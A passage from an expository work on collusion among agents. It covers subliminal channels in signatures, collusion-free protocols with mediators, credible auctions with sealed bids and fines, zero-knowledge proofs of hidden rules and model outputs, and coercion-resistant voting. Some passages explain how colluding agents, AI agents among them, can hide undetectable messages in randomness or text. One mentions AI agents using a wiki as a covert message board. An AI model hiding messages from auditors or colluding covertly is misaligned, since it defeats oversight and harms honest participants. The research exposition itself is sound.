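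Some digital signatures let the sender set the free bits directly. In the ElGamal scheme, a signer with the secret key *u* draws a random number *r* for each message *m*, computes a number *x* from *r*, and finds the *y* that satisfies

$$m \equiv ux + ry \pmod{p-1}.$$

Here *p* is a public prime number, and ≡ means both sides leave the same remainder when divided by *p* − 1. The signature consists of *x* and *y*, and anyone can check it with the public key. A partner who knows *u* can solve the equation for *r*, so the signer can replace *r* with a hidden message about as long as the visible one. But knowing *u* also lets the partner forge the signer's signature, so this channel suits accomplices who trust each other completely, such as two agents with the same owner.

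An auditor cannot confirm a suspicion by looking at the messages, because the partners can encrypt the hidden text first, which makes it look just like the random number an honest signer would have used. Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues cite a series of results showing that hidden communication is possible, and impossible to detect, in any system with some randomness. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text.

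### An auction that cryptography makes worse

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions radio frequencies, has long had a problem with bidders signalling to each other. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) describes one auction in which bidders found ways to divide the licences at low prices, although the rules prohibited explicit collusion. The bidders may in turn distrust the FCC, since an insider could leak their bids to a competitor.

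Secure multi-party computation seems to solve the second problem. It lets participants compute a joint result, such as the winner and the price, by exchanging encrypted messages that do not reveal their private inputs, so no auctioneer needs to see the bids. But these messages contain many random numbers that the bidders choose themselves.

The three sellers in the earlier example had costs of 60, 70 and 90. If they learn their costs only after the buyer has put them in separate rooms, where each writes down a single number, the first two cannot compare costs even if they had planned to collude. But if the buyer replaces the slips of paper with encrypted bids on a public screen, the first seller can post its bid and use the free bits to tell the second "my cost is 60, bid 90". If the second seller complies, the buyer pays 90 instead of 70. The change protects the bids from a dishonest auctioneer,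 but it also gives the sellers a channel they did not have before.

Standard security proofs do not reveal this danger because they treat all dishonest participants as a single attacker who knows everything that any of them knows. This is a sensible worst case for protecting honest users' secrets, but it assumes that dishonest participants can already communicate freely. Under that assumption, another channel does no harm, so designers had little reason to look for one.

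### Players in separate cages

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) proposed a stricter standard. It compares a protocol with an ideal version of the same game, in which a trusted party handles all the information. In the ideal version, each player sits in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can communicate only with the trusted party. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players who use it can achieve only what they could have achieved from their cages.

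A later and stricter version of this definition comes from Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (2009). Let *I* be any set of dishonest players, and let $A_i$ be the strategy that player *i* follows in the real protocol. For each $A_i$ there must be a strategy $S_i$ for a caged player such that

$$\text{Real}(A_i : i \in I) \approx \text{Caged}(S_i : i \in I),$$

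where ≈ means that nobody with realistic computing power can tell the joint results apart. Each $S_i$ may depend only on $A_i$. If it could also depend on the other players' strategies, the definition would allow in some of the coordination that it is supposed to exclude.

Lepinski and colleagues illustrate the standard with a card game. The trusted party shows player 1 three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 then publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 guesses the second and player 3 the third. Player 1 can always be right, but a correct guess about the first card gives player 2 no information about the second, so both can be right at most half the time. If the protocol lets player 1 freely choose one bit that player 2 sees before guessing, that bit can signal the second card's colour, and both can always be right.

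A protocol that uses only public messages fails in this game even if nobody hides anything in them. Before the game, players 1 and 2 can tell each other every secret key and random number they will use. Player 2 can then decrypt the cards the protocol sends to player 1. Private channels between players don't help either, because the two could talk over them.

Public messages could avoid hidden content if they contained no randomness, but an observer could then work out their contents, as with the encrypted coin toss. Alwen and Katz's group concludes that no protocol with a reasonable degree of privacy can be collusion-free over ordinary channels. The result assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on the same assumption.

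### Sealed envelopes

Lepinski and colleagues found a way to prevent hidden messages during a game by confining the randomness to a stage before it. The players first generate all the keys and random numbers they will need. They can hide messages at this stage, but they have not yet seen any cards, so they can only communicate what they could have said before they met. Once the game begins, each move has exactly one valid message, and if a player sends anything else, the others stop the game. Even the proofs that a player has followed the rules must have only one acceptable form, because the random numbers in an ordinary zero-knowledge proof would again let players send hidden messages.

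This works only if accomplices do not know each other's keys. Each player therefore writes a random string for every other player, seals it in a paper envelope and puts the envelope on the table. Nobody opens an envelope until all the envelopes are on the table, so no player can copy a string it has received into an envelope for an accomplice. Every player's secrets then depend on at least one string from an honest player, which its accomplices have not seen.

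The method needs a standard cryptographic assumption (the existence of trapdoor permutations) and a game with a fixed maximum length in which every move is public. Draw poker qualifies if everyone sees which of its five cards each player replaces. If the others learn only how many cards a player replaces, no collusion-free protocol exists. The player must then send its choice among 32 possible sets of cards in a message whose form others can see, and it can pick the set that gives the message the form it wants.

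The envelopes are the main difficulty for software agents. Later designs added a ballot box that physically shuffles its contents. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) argues that neither the envelopes nor the ballot box can exist under standard computational and systems assumptions. Alwen, shelat and Visconti add that even a physical version would have to rule out marks on the envelopes and differences in timing or temperature. If a company were trusted to imitate the ballot box online, everyone's secrets would depend on it, so it might as well run the whole auction. Abdolmaleki and colleagues later proposed a way to avoid hidden messages in zero-knowledge proofs without using envelopes, but their method relies on an honest preparatory phase.

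### A mediator that rewrites every message

Alwen, shelat and Visconti took the opposite approach. They let agents use as much randomness as they like, but all messages pass through a mediator that adds its own randomness, which destroys anything hidden in them.

Their simplest example is a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender seals a value using a random number and sends the result to the mediator, with a proof that it knows what is inside. The mediator seals this envelope inside another, using its own random number, and passes only the outer envelope to the receiver. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the value and its random number to the mediator. The mediator passes on the value and proves that it was inside both envelopes, without revealing either random number. The receiver sees nothing the sender chose except the value. In this basic version the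 mediator reads the value when the sender opens the commitment, but they also outline a version in which it does not.

Alwen and Katz's group extended the method to any joint computation. Their construction starts from an ordinary secure protocol and handles each message as follows:

1. The agent whose turn it is runs a joint computation with the mediator. The mediator receives the agent's next message in the original protocol, together with the agent's signature.
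2. The mediator seals the message and signature separately for each of the other agents, with fresh random numbers, and sends them the results.
3. The other agents confirm to the mediator what they received. The mediator then proves to each of them, again without revealing the contents, that all of them hold the same message.

When the last message is complete, each agent runs a final computation with the mediator and learns its own result. The agents never see one another's messages and cannot read even their own.

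If the mediator is honest, an agent can signal only by refusing to continue. In the earlier design, an agent could choose the round in which to quit, so a protocol with 1,024 rounds let it send about 10 bits. The 2009 protocol prevents this, which Alwen, shelat and Visconti had thought impossible. When an agent quits, the mediator sends sealed dummy messages in its place until the end. The others then learn only whether somebody quit, which is a single bit.

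A dishonest mediator can carry messages between accomplices, so the protocol no longer prevents collusion, but its ordinary guarantees still hold. The mediator sees the messages of the original protocol, but these are designed to reveal nothing about honest agents' inputs. Signatures prevent it from altering the messages, although it can stop the computation. It could also split the agents into groups and run a different auction with each. To prevent this, the agents need to know one another's public keys, or at least trust the mediator to distribute them honestly.

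This division of trust suits an auctioneer that wants to prevent collusion. The Maccabi Health Fund in Israel once seated competing insurers in separate rooms, searched them for phones, and sent an auctioneer from room to room to collect bids. Alwen and colleagues point out that a server could have done the auctioneer's job. The arrangement is less suitable when the auctioneer may itself make secret deals with bidders, as some blockchain miners can, but it still limits what the auctioneer can do. The buyer in the procurement example could cut the price by having the second seller bid just above the first. If the buyer cannot see the first seller's bid, the second seller has to guess and may win the contract at a loss.

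### When the agents already have a small channel

A collusion-free protocol may still be dangerous if its users have even a narrow channel elsewhere. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) gives a counterexample that adds a locker service to a collusion-free protocol. The first agent gives the mediator a 256-bit secret and receives a random 128-bit code. The mediator gives the secret to the second agent if that agent presents the right code. If the agents have no other channel, the second has practically no chance of guessing the code, so the protocol remains collusion-free. But if the first agent can send the 128-bit code by another route, the second can use it to get the 256-bit secret.

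A collusion-preserving protocol rules out such amplification. Agents who combine it with any outside channels can communicate no more than if they combined those channels with the ideal, trusted version of the protocol. This stronger guarantee is necessary when agents take part in many auctions at once, because a leaky protocol in one auction gives them an outside channel for another.

Two agents who can each tell when a protocol moves from one stage to the next share a clock that isolated players would not have. The 2012 construction therefore hides the current stage from everyone and lets agents coordinate only the moment when they receive their results. As before, the construction keeps its ordinary security if the mediator is corrupt.

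The 2012 paper also shows that any communication system that supports collusion-preserving versions of all reasonable tasks must isolate the agents, generate its own randomness and adapt to the task. Ordinary networks and public broadcasts cannot meet all three conditions. A mediator can, but the agents must have no other connection to one another.

*Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) replaces the mediator with trusted hardware. The agents communicate over a public channel that shows who sent each message, and each agent uses an honestly manufactured device. The devices presumably serve the same purpose as the envelopes, holding secrets that their owners cannot share in advance. If the hardware is compromised, the agents lose the protection against collusion but keep the ordinary guarantees.

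The protection also fails if an agent aborts. The protocol then identifies a culprit, and Ciampi and colleagues add collateral and compensation to make aborting unprofitable. But a secret payment from an outsider could outweigh the collateral, as with the deposit in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What isolated players can still do

None of these protocols stops players from following agreements they made beforehand. Partners who share a secret key can still act on the same secret coin flips while isolated. The sellers in separate rooms could have agreed in advance that the second would always bid 90, though this plan is cruder than one that uses their actual costs. If the first seller's cost turned out to be 95, the ring might lose a contract that the second could have fulfilled for 70. Isolation makes collusion less precise, and it helps most when the important information arrives after the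 players have been separated.

A protocol also cannot block communication that takes place outside it. Lepinski and colleagues mention coughing, winking and the timing of messages. For AI agents, the obvious example is the old wiki that some used as a message board in 2026. A mediator that rewrites every official message would not have stopped this. The proofs assume that participants are isolated, so someone has to isolate them by other means.

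Permitted moves can be signals, as the FCC's bidders showed. If an auction accepts any whole number from 1 to 1,000, each bid can carry almost 10 bits. Allowing only multiples of 100 cuts this to about 3.3 bits but makes prices less exact. Signalling may also be expensive, since a bidder that bids high to send a message may win and have to pay. A collusion-free protocol doesn't reduce this signalling, because caged players could make the same bids, so reducing it requires changing the auction's rules.

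If the card game is repeated with no fixed end, player 1 can use each guess to reveal one more bit of the secrets it received in its envelopes, so player 2 eventually knows them all and can read player 1's cards. New envelopes do not help, because the players could use them to pass notes about earlier rounds. Lepinski and colleagues prove that no protocol with public messages and envelopes is collusion-free for this game. Agents that trade in the same market for months are in a similar position. A designer could divide the trading into short sessions with new keys for each, but the agents could then talk between sessions.

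## Committing publicly without disclosing the contents

Isolating agents limits what they can tell each other, but it doesn't help an agent that wants others to rely on its promise. That agent has to publish something they can check. Publishing everything may reveal its bid, price limits or program, so it needs a way to commit publicly while keeping the contents private.

### A sealed bid of 60

Suppose an agent wants to bid 60 in an auction that is still open. It can start with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that looks random. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

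Publishing the hash of "60" alone would reveal the bid. If bids are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a rival can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and find the match. The agent therefore draws a random value of, say, 128 bits and hashes it together with the bid. The rival would then have to try each bid with $2^{128}$ random values, far more than any computer could test.

After bidding closes, the agent opens its bid by publishing 60 and the random value so anyone can check them. It cannot claim that it bid 45, because it would have to find a random value that produces the same string when combined with 45.

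With some commitment schemes, a rival can exploit a sealed bid without reading it. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes the Pedersen scheme, which seals a bid *m* with a random value *r* as $g^m h^r$, where *g* and *h* are public numbers. Anyone who multiplies this by $g^2$ gets a valid seal on *m* + 2. A rival could turn an agent's sealed bid of 60 into a sealed 62, wait for the agent to open its bid, and then open the 62 with the same random value. Auctions therefore need a non-malleable scheme, which prevents such conversions.

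The agent may also refuse to open its bid. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, it could seal bids of 60 and 45 under two names and wait for the others to open theirs. If the best rival bid is 40, the agent opens only the 45 and saves 15. Requiring a deposit of more than 15 on each sealed bid, forfeited if the bid is not opened, would remove this gain, and a deposit as large as the bid itself would always be enough. But an honest agent that loses its connection before it can open its bid would also forfeit its deposit.

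### The auctioneer's false bid

Sealing also protects bidders against an auctioneer who invents bids. In a second-price auction with bids of 100 and 60, for example, the auctioneer could invent a bid of 99 and charge the winner 99 instead of 60. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, explain why no bidder can detect this fraud alone if the auctioneer communicates privately with each of them. The winner cannot rule out that somebody else really bid 99, and the loser learns only that it lost.

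Akbarpour and Li call a deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees is consistent with the auctioneer having followed the rules. An auction is credible if no safe deviation makes the auctioneer better off than following the rules.

Auctioneers do face this temptation. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who ran second-price auctions by mail and admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. They also cite a trade newsletter's report that some online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

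Two other common auctions are credible, but each has a drawback. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a false bid cannot raise the price, but bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and each bidder can stay in until the price reaches its value. An auctioneer who invents a rival bid at 99 doesn't know that the real bidder would go to 100, and may lose the sale by pushing too far. But this auction can take many rounds, and some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds.

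Akbarpour and Li prove that the conflict is unavoidable in their setting, where bidders' values are independent and only the winner pays. An auction that earns the seller the most on average can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: it finishes in one round, it makes truthful bidding optimal, and it is credible.

### A fine for bids that stay sealed

Ferreira and Weinberg avoid the conflict by adding a second round and assuming that the auctioneer cannot break a commitment scheme:

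1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a sealed bid, and the auctioneer forwards it to the other bidders.
2. Each bidder then opens its bid, and the auctioneer forwards the openings.
3. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest, or the minimum price if that is higher.
4. Anyone who sealed a bid but did not open it pays a fine to the winner.

The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but it must seal their bids before it learns that the real ones are 100 and 60. A false bid chosen blindly works like a minimum price, so it does not help an auctioneer that has already set the most profitable minimum.

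The fine is necessary because the auctioneer could otherwise seal several false bids and open only the useful ones. In an example from Ferreira and Weinberg, a single buyer values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. The auctioneer seals a false bid of 2 and waits for the buyer to open theirs. If the buyer's bid is 2, the auctioneer opens the false bid and collects 2. If the buyer's bid is 1, the auctioneer keeps the false bid sealed and collects 1.

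| Auctioneer's revenue | Buyer's value is 1 | Buyer's value is 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false bid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False bid of 2, no fine | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| False bid of 2, fine of 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With the fine, the auctioneer earns nothing when the buyer's value is 1. It either opens the false bid and loses the sale, or collects 1 and pays it back to the buyer as a fine. The fine has to go to the winner because an auctioneer that kept the fines would only be paying itself.

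How large the fine must be depends on how much buyers might be willing to pay. If no buyer would ever pay more than 200, a fine just above 200 is always enough, because the auctioneer would lose money on any sale made by hiding a false bid. If the chance of a very high value shrinks at least as fast as in an exponential distribution, a much smaller fine, equal to the best minimum price, is enough for any number of bidders.

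No fine deters a dishonest auctioneer if extremely high buyer values are too common. Suppose the chance that a buyer's value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*. An honest auctioneer earns 1 on average, whatever price it sets. A dishonest one can seal a series of increasingly enormous false bids. If the buyer's bid reaches the lowest of them, the auctioneer opens the false bids up to the buyer's bid and pays the fine for the rest. It rarely has to pay, because the buyer's bid seldom gets that high. With ten false bids, the calculation in Ferreira and Weinberg gives average revenue of at least 9.8, however large the fine is. Real buyers have budgets, so in practice deposits may have to be very large when a few buyers might pay vastly more than the rest.

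Ferreira and Weinberg object to secure multi-party computation as an alternative because most such protocols rely on an honest majority of participants. An online auctioneer can create thousands of fake bidders, who may well outnumber the real ones.

### When everyone sees the same messages

The auctioneer in this design still carries all the messages and can use that position to cheat. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) shows how the auctioneer can deal with two buyers at different times.

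Suppose A has sealed a bid of 60 and the fine is 30. At 10:00 p.m. the auctioneer tells A that bidding has closed, and A opens its bid. The auctioneer has not yet told B that bidding is over. It now seals a false bid of 90, which is A's bid plus the fine, and forwards it to B alone. What happens next depends on B's bid:

- If B bid 100, the auctioneer opens everything, and B pays 90 instead of 60.
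- If B bid 75, the auctioneer keeps the 90 sealed. B wins and pays 60 but receives the fine, so the auctioneer keeps only 30.
- If B bid 50, A wins and pays 50, as in an honest auction. A never hears of the false bidder, and B believes that the false bidder won.

The trick is profitable if, when B outbids A, it often does so by a wide margin. Neither buyer can notice anything wrong without sharing information with the other.

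Chitra and colleagues therefore have everyone post messages on a public channel, such as a blockchain. The auctioneer can add messages of its own but cannot delete, delay or alter anyone else's. Both buyers see the same sealed bids and the same closing time, so the auctioneer can no longer choose a false bid after reading a real one.

This change makes the auction credible for many distributions where it previously failed, including some in which very high values are fairly common. The deposits can be very large, though. If there are ten buyers and the chance of a value above *x* falls as 1/*x*², the deposit in Chitra and colleagues' proof is 80 times the minimum price. At a minimum price of 50, each buyer would have to put up 4,000. They acknowledge that the need for large deposits is a limitation. The ladder of false bids also still works in the 1/*x* case, since a single buyer has no other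 buyers to compare information with.

The deposits can be avoided, but the alternatives take time. Encryption that anyone can open after a fixed period would stop bidders from keeping their bids sealed, but Chitra and colleagues note that it lengthens the auction and relies on stronger assumptions. Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg (2022), in *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions*, combine sealed bids with an ascending price. Their auction needs no assumption about how buyers' values are distributed, and the average number of rounds stays constant, though some auctions can take much longer.

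A public ledger protects bidders from the auctioneer but doesn't protect the auctioneer from colluding bidders. It may even help them collude, because they can hide signals in the random values of their sealed bids. A mediator that re-randomised every message would destroy these signals, but the bidders would then depend on it to deliver their messages.

### A rule that nobody else sees

So far the rules of the auction have been public and only the bids private. A seller may also want to hide the rules. For example, a buyer might be able to work out the seller's costs from a carefully calculated price.

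The usual solution is to entrust the secret to a third party, as the German poet Goethe did when he wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for one of his works. He gave a secret minimum price to his lawyer, but the lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, a paper they revised in June 2026, retell the story and show how to replace the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs. Their protocol has four steps:

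1. A public source generates random numbers that none of the participants controls.
2. The designer publishes a sealed description of the rule, with a proof that the rule has certain properties. Typically these are that nobody loses by taking part and that nobody gains by misreporting its value.
3. The participants check the proof and report their values.
4. The designer announces the outcome, with a proof that the sealed rule produces it from these reports.

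In one example, a seller sets two prices for an item. The first buys a 50 percent chance of getting it, and the second buys the remaining 50 percent. The buyer reports a value, and the rule compares half of that value with each price. If half the value is below the first price, the buyer gets nothing and pays nothing. If it reaches the first price but not the second, the buyer gets the 50 percent chance and pays the first price. If it reaches both, the buyer gets the item for certain and pays both.

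Whether the buyer should tell the truth depends on the order of the prices. The table shows the average gain of a buyer whose value is 8:

| Buyer's report | First price 2, second price 5 | First price 5, second price 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (true) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 |
| 10 (false) | 8 − 7 = 1 | 8 − 7 = 1 |

Canetti and colleagues show that truthful reporting is always optimal for the buyer if and only if the first price is no higher than the second. Prices of 2 and 5 meet this condition, but with prices of 5 and 2, an honest buyer gets nothing, while one that exaggerates gets the item at a profit. The seller therefore has to prove that the condition holds while both prices stay hidden from the buyer.

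It begins by writing both prices in binary, as 010 and 101, and sealing each digit separately. The public source has supplied two numbers, *g* and *h*. The seller seals a digit by drawing a random exponent ρ and publishing

$$C = g^{\rho} \text{ if the digit is 0}, \qquad C = h^{\rho} \text{ if the digit is 1},$$

keeping only the remainder after division by a very large prime. Random powers of *g* and *h* look alike, so *C* hides the digit. To open it, the seller reveals ρ. A seller that could open the same *C* both ways could also work out which power of *g* equals *h*. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve for numbers this large, and much of internet security already depends on it.

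The first price is no higher than the second if at least one of these statements is true at every digit:

- The first price has a 0 there.
- The second price has a 1 there.
- At some earlier digit, the first price has a 0 and the second has a 1.

For 010 and 101, the first statement is true at the first and last digits. At the middle digit, the first price has a 1 and the second has a 0, but the third statement is true because of the first digit. Each statement amounts to a claim that the seller knows certain exponents. A standard cryptographic method lets someone prove they know at least one secret on a list without revealing which, and Canetti and colleagues extend it to cover these combinations. The buyer learns only that the prices are in the right order.

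Suppose the buyer reports its true value of 8. The seller opens the first price, 2, and proves that the second is above 4, and then the buyer and seller hold a public draw for the item. If the buyer had reported 3, the seller would have proved only that the first price was above 1.5. If the buyer had reported 10, it would have paid 7, and the seller would have proved that the two prices add up to 7 without revealing either one. To prove the sum, the seller also seals the digits carried in the addition and proves that every step is correct. The same approach works for any calculation a computer can do, because it can be broken down into steps on single digits.

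The odds of a random draw can also stay secret. In another example, the buyer pays either a fixed large sum or nothing, with the odds set so that the average payment equals a hidden price. The seller first commits to a random number without revealing it, and the buyer then announces its own. Combining the two numbers digit by digit gives a random result if at least one party is honest. The seller then proves what the buyer owes without revealing the odds.

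### What the proofs guarantee

Canetti and colleagues prove that a protocol of this kind exists for any rule that can be written as a program and for any number of participants. The protocol can hide even the general type of rule, such as which of several well-known methods a school system uses to assign places.

They define secrecy by a guessing game. Take two rules, 1 and 2, that both have the promised properties and produce the same outcome from the participants' reports. An observer sees all the messages from a run with one of them and tries to say which rule it was. The protocol is hiding if, for every observer with computing power below a chosen limit,

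$$\left|\Pr[\text{observer says 1} \mid \text{rule 1}] - \Pr[\text{observer says 1} \mid \text{rule 2}]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The protocol is committing if a cheating designer almost always fails the checks. Whatever the designer does, there must be a rule *M* that has the promised properties and was already fixed before the participants reported their values *t*, such that the announced outcome *x* satisfies

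$$\Pr[\text{all checks pass and } x \neq M(t)] \le \varepsilon.$$

Designers can make ε tiny while placing a modest burden on honest users. Canetti and colleagues say the simple pricing examples need so little computation that they could run on a smartwatch.

The method extends to contracts. An employer could prove that a sealed contract pays a worker a fixed share of net revenue, and that the share makes effort worthwhile, without disclosing the share or its costs. Canetti and colleagues point out that an employer could hire several agents this way without letting them compare terms.

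The guarantees hold only if the random numbers in the first step come from a source the designer doesn't control. If the seller in the example had chosen *h* as a known power of *g*, it could have opened every digit either way. Participants also have to trust their own software, although independent experts can audit it, as they do with the encryption in web browsers. The examples would need different mathematics if large quantum computers became available.

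The final proof shows that the sealed rule produces a price of 99 from reported bids of 100, 99 and 60, but not that a real bidder made the bid of 99. If participants report their bids one after another, a seller using a false identity can report last. Adding sealed bids and fines to the protocol would help prevent this.

A designer can prove only what it can state formally. A firm could prove to a regulator that its auction follows a precise rule without exposing trade secrets, but Canetti and colleagues accept that someone may have to inspect the auction to judge whether it respects the spirit of the law. They also exclude the choice between competing offers. An agent that knows only that two hidden contracts are both fair cannot tell which is better.

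### Proving which program acted

An agent's owner can commit to the agent's program in the same way as to a hidden rule. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. For each output, the owner provides a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from a stated input. A counterpart can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

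The difficulty is that these proofs take a lot of computation. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that existing methods could handle models about the size of MobileNet, an image classifier, or GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Generating an output with a proof took 10 to 20 times as long as generating it without one on an ordinary processor. They expected better software and hardware to reduce this overhead. These figures are three years old and concern models that were small even then, so they are a poor guide to how much computation it takes to prove what a current model did.

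Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the owner could also run the model a hundred times, get a valid proof for each answer, and publish only the one it likes best. Preventing this requires random numbers from a source that the owner doesn't control, as in the hidden draw. The seal also has to cover the agent's instructions and memory, because the same model may cooperate under one prompt and cheat under another.

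Trusted hardware avoids the need to prove every step. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A counterpart checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The hash identifies the program but does not show what it does, so somebody the counterpart trusts must have read the code, or the owner must supply a separate proof about it.

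Some promises depend on how an agent learned as well as what it does now. Sun and colleagues note that some learning methods require agents to know one another's parameters, and that others produce cooperation only if every agent was trained by an agreed procedure. A proof about one output doesn't show how the agent was trained. Agents that distrust both the available proofs and the mediators who vouch for them can instead try to predict each other from past behaviour, but according to Sun and colleagues, they may then lose some of the benefits of coordination.

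### The program shown and the program that acts

A more serious objection is that the counterpart may be examining the wrong program. In the deposit example, A could prove to B that one chip is running a cooperative program, then send its real move from another computer.

The remedy is to tie the move to the program. For example, the program can generate a signing key inside the trusted hardware and never release it. The smart contract that runs the game can then reject any move not signed with that key. A contract could also require a zero-knowledge proof with every move. A's owner then can't replace the program's decision with its own, and C's secret offer of 4 for defecting is useless if the program ignores offers and there is no other way to defect.

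C could instead pay A's owner to give the program false information. A program committed to cooperating if and only if B does will defect once it receives a convincing report that B has defected, and the signature on its move will be genuine. C could also pay the owner to switch the machine off, which only a deposit would discourage. If defecting means leaking a file or delivering late, the owner may be able to do it without the program.

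This arrangement comes closer than the others to ruling out competing commitments, but only for moves made with that key. It gives no information about A's other accounts or its owner's other contracts.

The same limitation applies to commit-and-reveal and to hidden rules, because each proof covers only a string that somebody chose to publish. The ring of sellers in the procurement auction could seal their agreed bids, open them on time and get all their deposits back. An employer could likewise prove that one sealed contract is fair, then reverse its effect with a second contract it never publishes.

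In the table, existence means that the commitment was made, execution that it was kept, and exclusivity that no other commitment overrides it.

| Method | Existence | Execution | Exclusivity | What it reveals | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-and-reveal with a deposit | Yes | Shows whether the agent opened its bid and penalises refusal | No | The bid, once opened | The hash function and whoever holds the deposit |
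| Sealed bids and fines, with the auctioneer carrying messages | Yes, to bidders who receive the sealed bid | Removes the auctioneer's gain from cheating if very high values are rare | No | Opened bids | The commitment scheme, the collection of fines and the estimates of buyers' values |
| Sealed bids and fines on a public ledger | Yes, to everyone | Works for more kinds of buyers, but may need huge deposits | No | Opened bids | As above, and the ledger's delivery of every message |
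| Hidden rule with zero-knowledge proofs | Yes, including the promised properties | Yes, for the reported values | No | The properties, reports and outcome | The source of the public random numbers and one's own software |
| Proof that a sealed model produced an output | Yes | Yes, for the stated input | No | The output and any input needed for the check | The sources of the input and of the random numbers |
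| Attestation by trusted hardware | Yes, for the program loaded | Yes, for moves tied to that program | No, except for moves that require its key | The program's hash | The chip's manufacturer and whoever has checked the code |

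## Making undisclosed commitments hard to enforce

Designers can try to make secret agreements unreliable, even though nobody can prove directly that none exist. They can target any of the things the parties need. Someone who buys a vote or a losing bid needs evidence that the seller delivered, and the two also have to settle on a price, trust each other not to confess, and find a way to enforce the deal.

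### A vote that nobody can prove

In the earlier voting example, an attacker offered members $1 each to approve a transfer that would cost each of them $100. The offer works only if the attacker can see how each member voted. Otherwise members can take the dollar and vote against the transfer.

A polling booth removes this evidence, but online voting tends to bring it back. In a common design, each voter encrypts a choice, signs it and posts it on a public bulletin board. A group of servers then shuffles and decrypts the votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A vote buyer can still confirm how someone voted by giving them a ready-made encrypted vote and checking that it appears on the board under their name.

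A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted, even if they want to. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, describe three attacks that receipt-freeness does not prevent:

- Randomisation: the attacker makes people submit random ballots. Nobody learns whom they voted for, but this still helps a party if the victims live in its opponent's stronghold.
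- Forced abstention: the attacker looks up who voted and punishes anyone who did.
- Simulation: the attacker demands a voter's secret key, checks that it is genuine and votes in that person's place.

They call a system coercion-resistant if an attacker cannot tell whether a voter obeyed. Their own scheme achieves this by hiding who is voting:

1. A registrar gives each voter a secret credential through a channel that nobody can tap, perhaps by post. It publishes a list of voters' names with the credentials in encrypted form.
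2. Each voter anonymously posts an encrypted choice together with an encrypted credential.
3. The tallying authorities shuffle the ballots and compare the credentials with the list, without learning which voter any of them belongs to. They discard ballots that match nothing on the list, count the rest and publish a proof that the count is correct.

A voter under pressure can give the attacker a fake credential and later vote with the real one. The attacker cannot tell the two apart or see whether the voter took part at all. But the attacker learns how many ballots had fake credentials, so honest participants or the authorities need to add some fake ballots themselves.

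The scheme requires an honest registrar, a majority of honest tallying authorities and an anonymous way to post ballots. It also has to forbid write-in candidates if the full results are public, because an attacker could tell each victim to write in a different random string and then look for those strings. Its main practical problem was that the authorities' work grows with the square of the number of voters, so ten times as many voters means a hundred times as much work. Juels and colleagues considered it practical only for small elections.

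Even under a perfect scheme of this kind, the attacker can pay for the result instead of for individual votes. Suppose the attacker promises 5,001 of the 10,000 members slightly more than $100 each if the transfer goes through. Those members now want it to succeed, so nobody needs to see their ballots. Removing the evidence of how members voted raises the total bribe from $5,001 to about $500,000, which would stop many attackers, but this attack is still profitable because $1 million is at stake.

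### An operator that knows every vote

Blockchains make vote buying easier because they record every action permanently. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a remedy that keeps the public record but makes it useless as a receipt. Buterin (2019), in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, describes a voting system with a single operator:

1. Each voter registers a public key in a smart contract and pays a deposit. Anyone else who can sign with the matching secret key can take the deposit and have the account removed, so sharing the key is risky.
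2. During the vote, people post messages that only the operator can decrypt. A message contains either a vote or a new key, signed with the voter's current key.
3. The operator goes through the messages in order. It ignores any message whose signature does not match the voter's current key, and a later valid vote replaces an earlier one.
4. The operator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it processed every message correctly.

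An agent that sells its vote can show the buyer an encrypted message and prove that it contains "yes", but cannot prove that the message counted. The agent may have changed its key beforehand, which would make the message invalid, and then used the new key to vote "no". If the agent gives the buyer its original key instead, the two can race to change the key first. Buterin puts the buyer's chance of winning at 50 percent.

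The operator sees how everyone voted and which messages counted. It cannot alter the result or leave out votes, because its proof would fail, although it could presumably still block the result by refusing to publish. But it can tell a buyer which sellers kept their word, so a buyer who bribes the operator regains all the evidence that the design removes. Buterin suggests dividing the operator's role among several parties, so that a buyer would have to corrupt a certain number of them.

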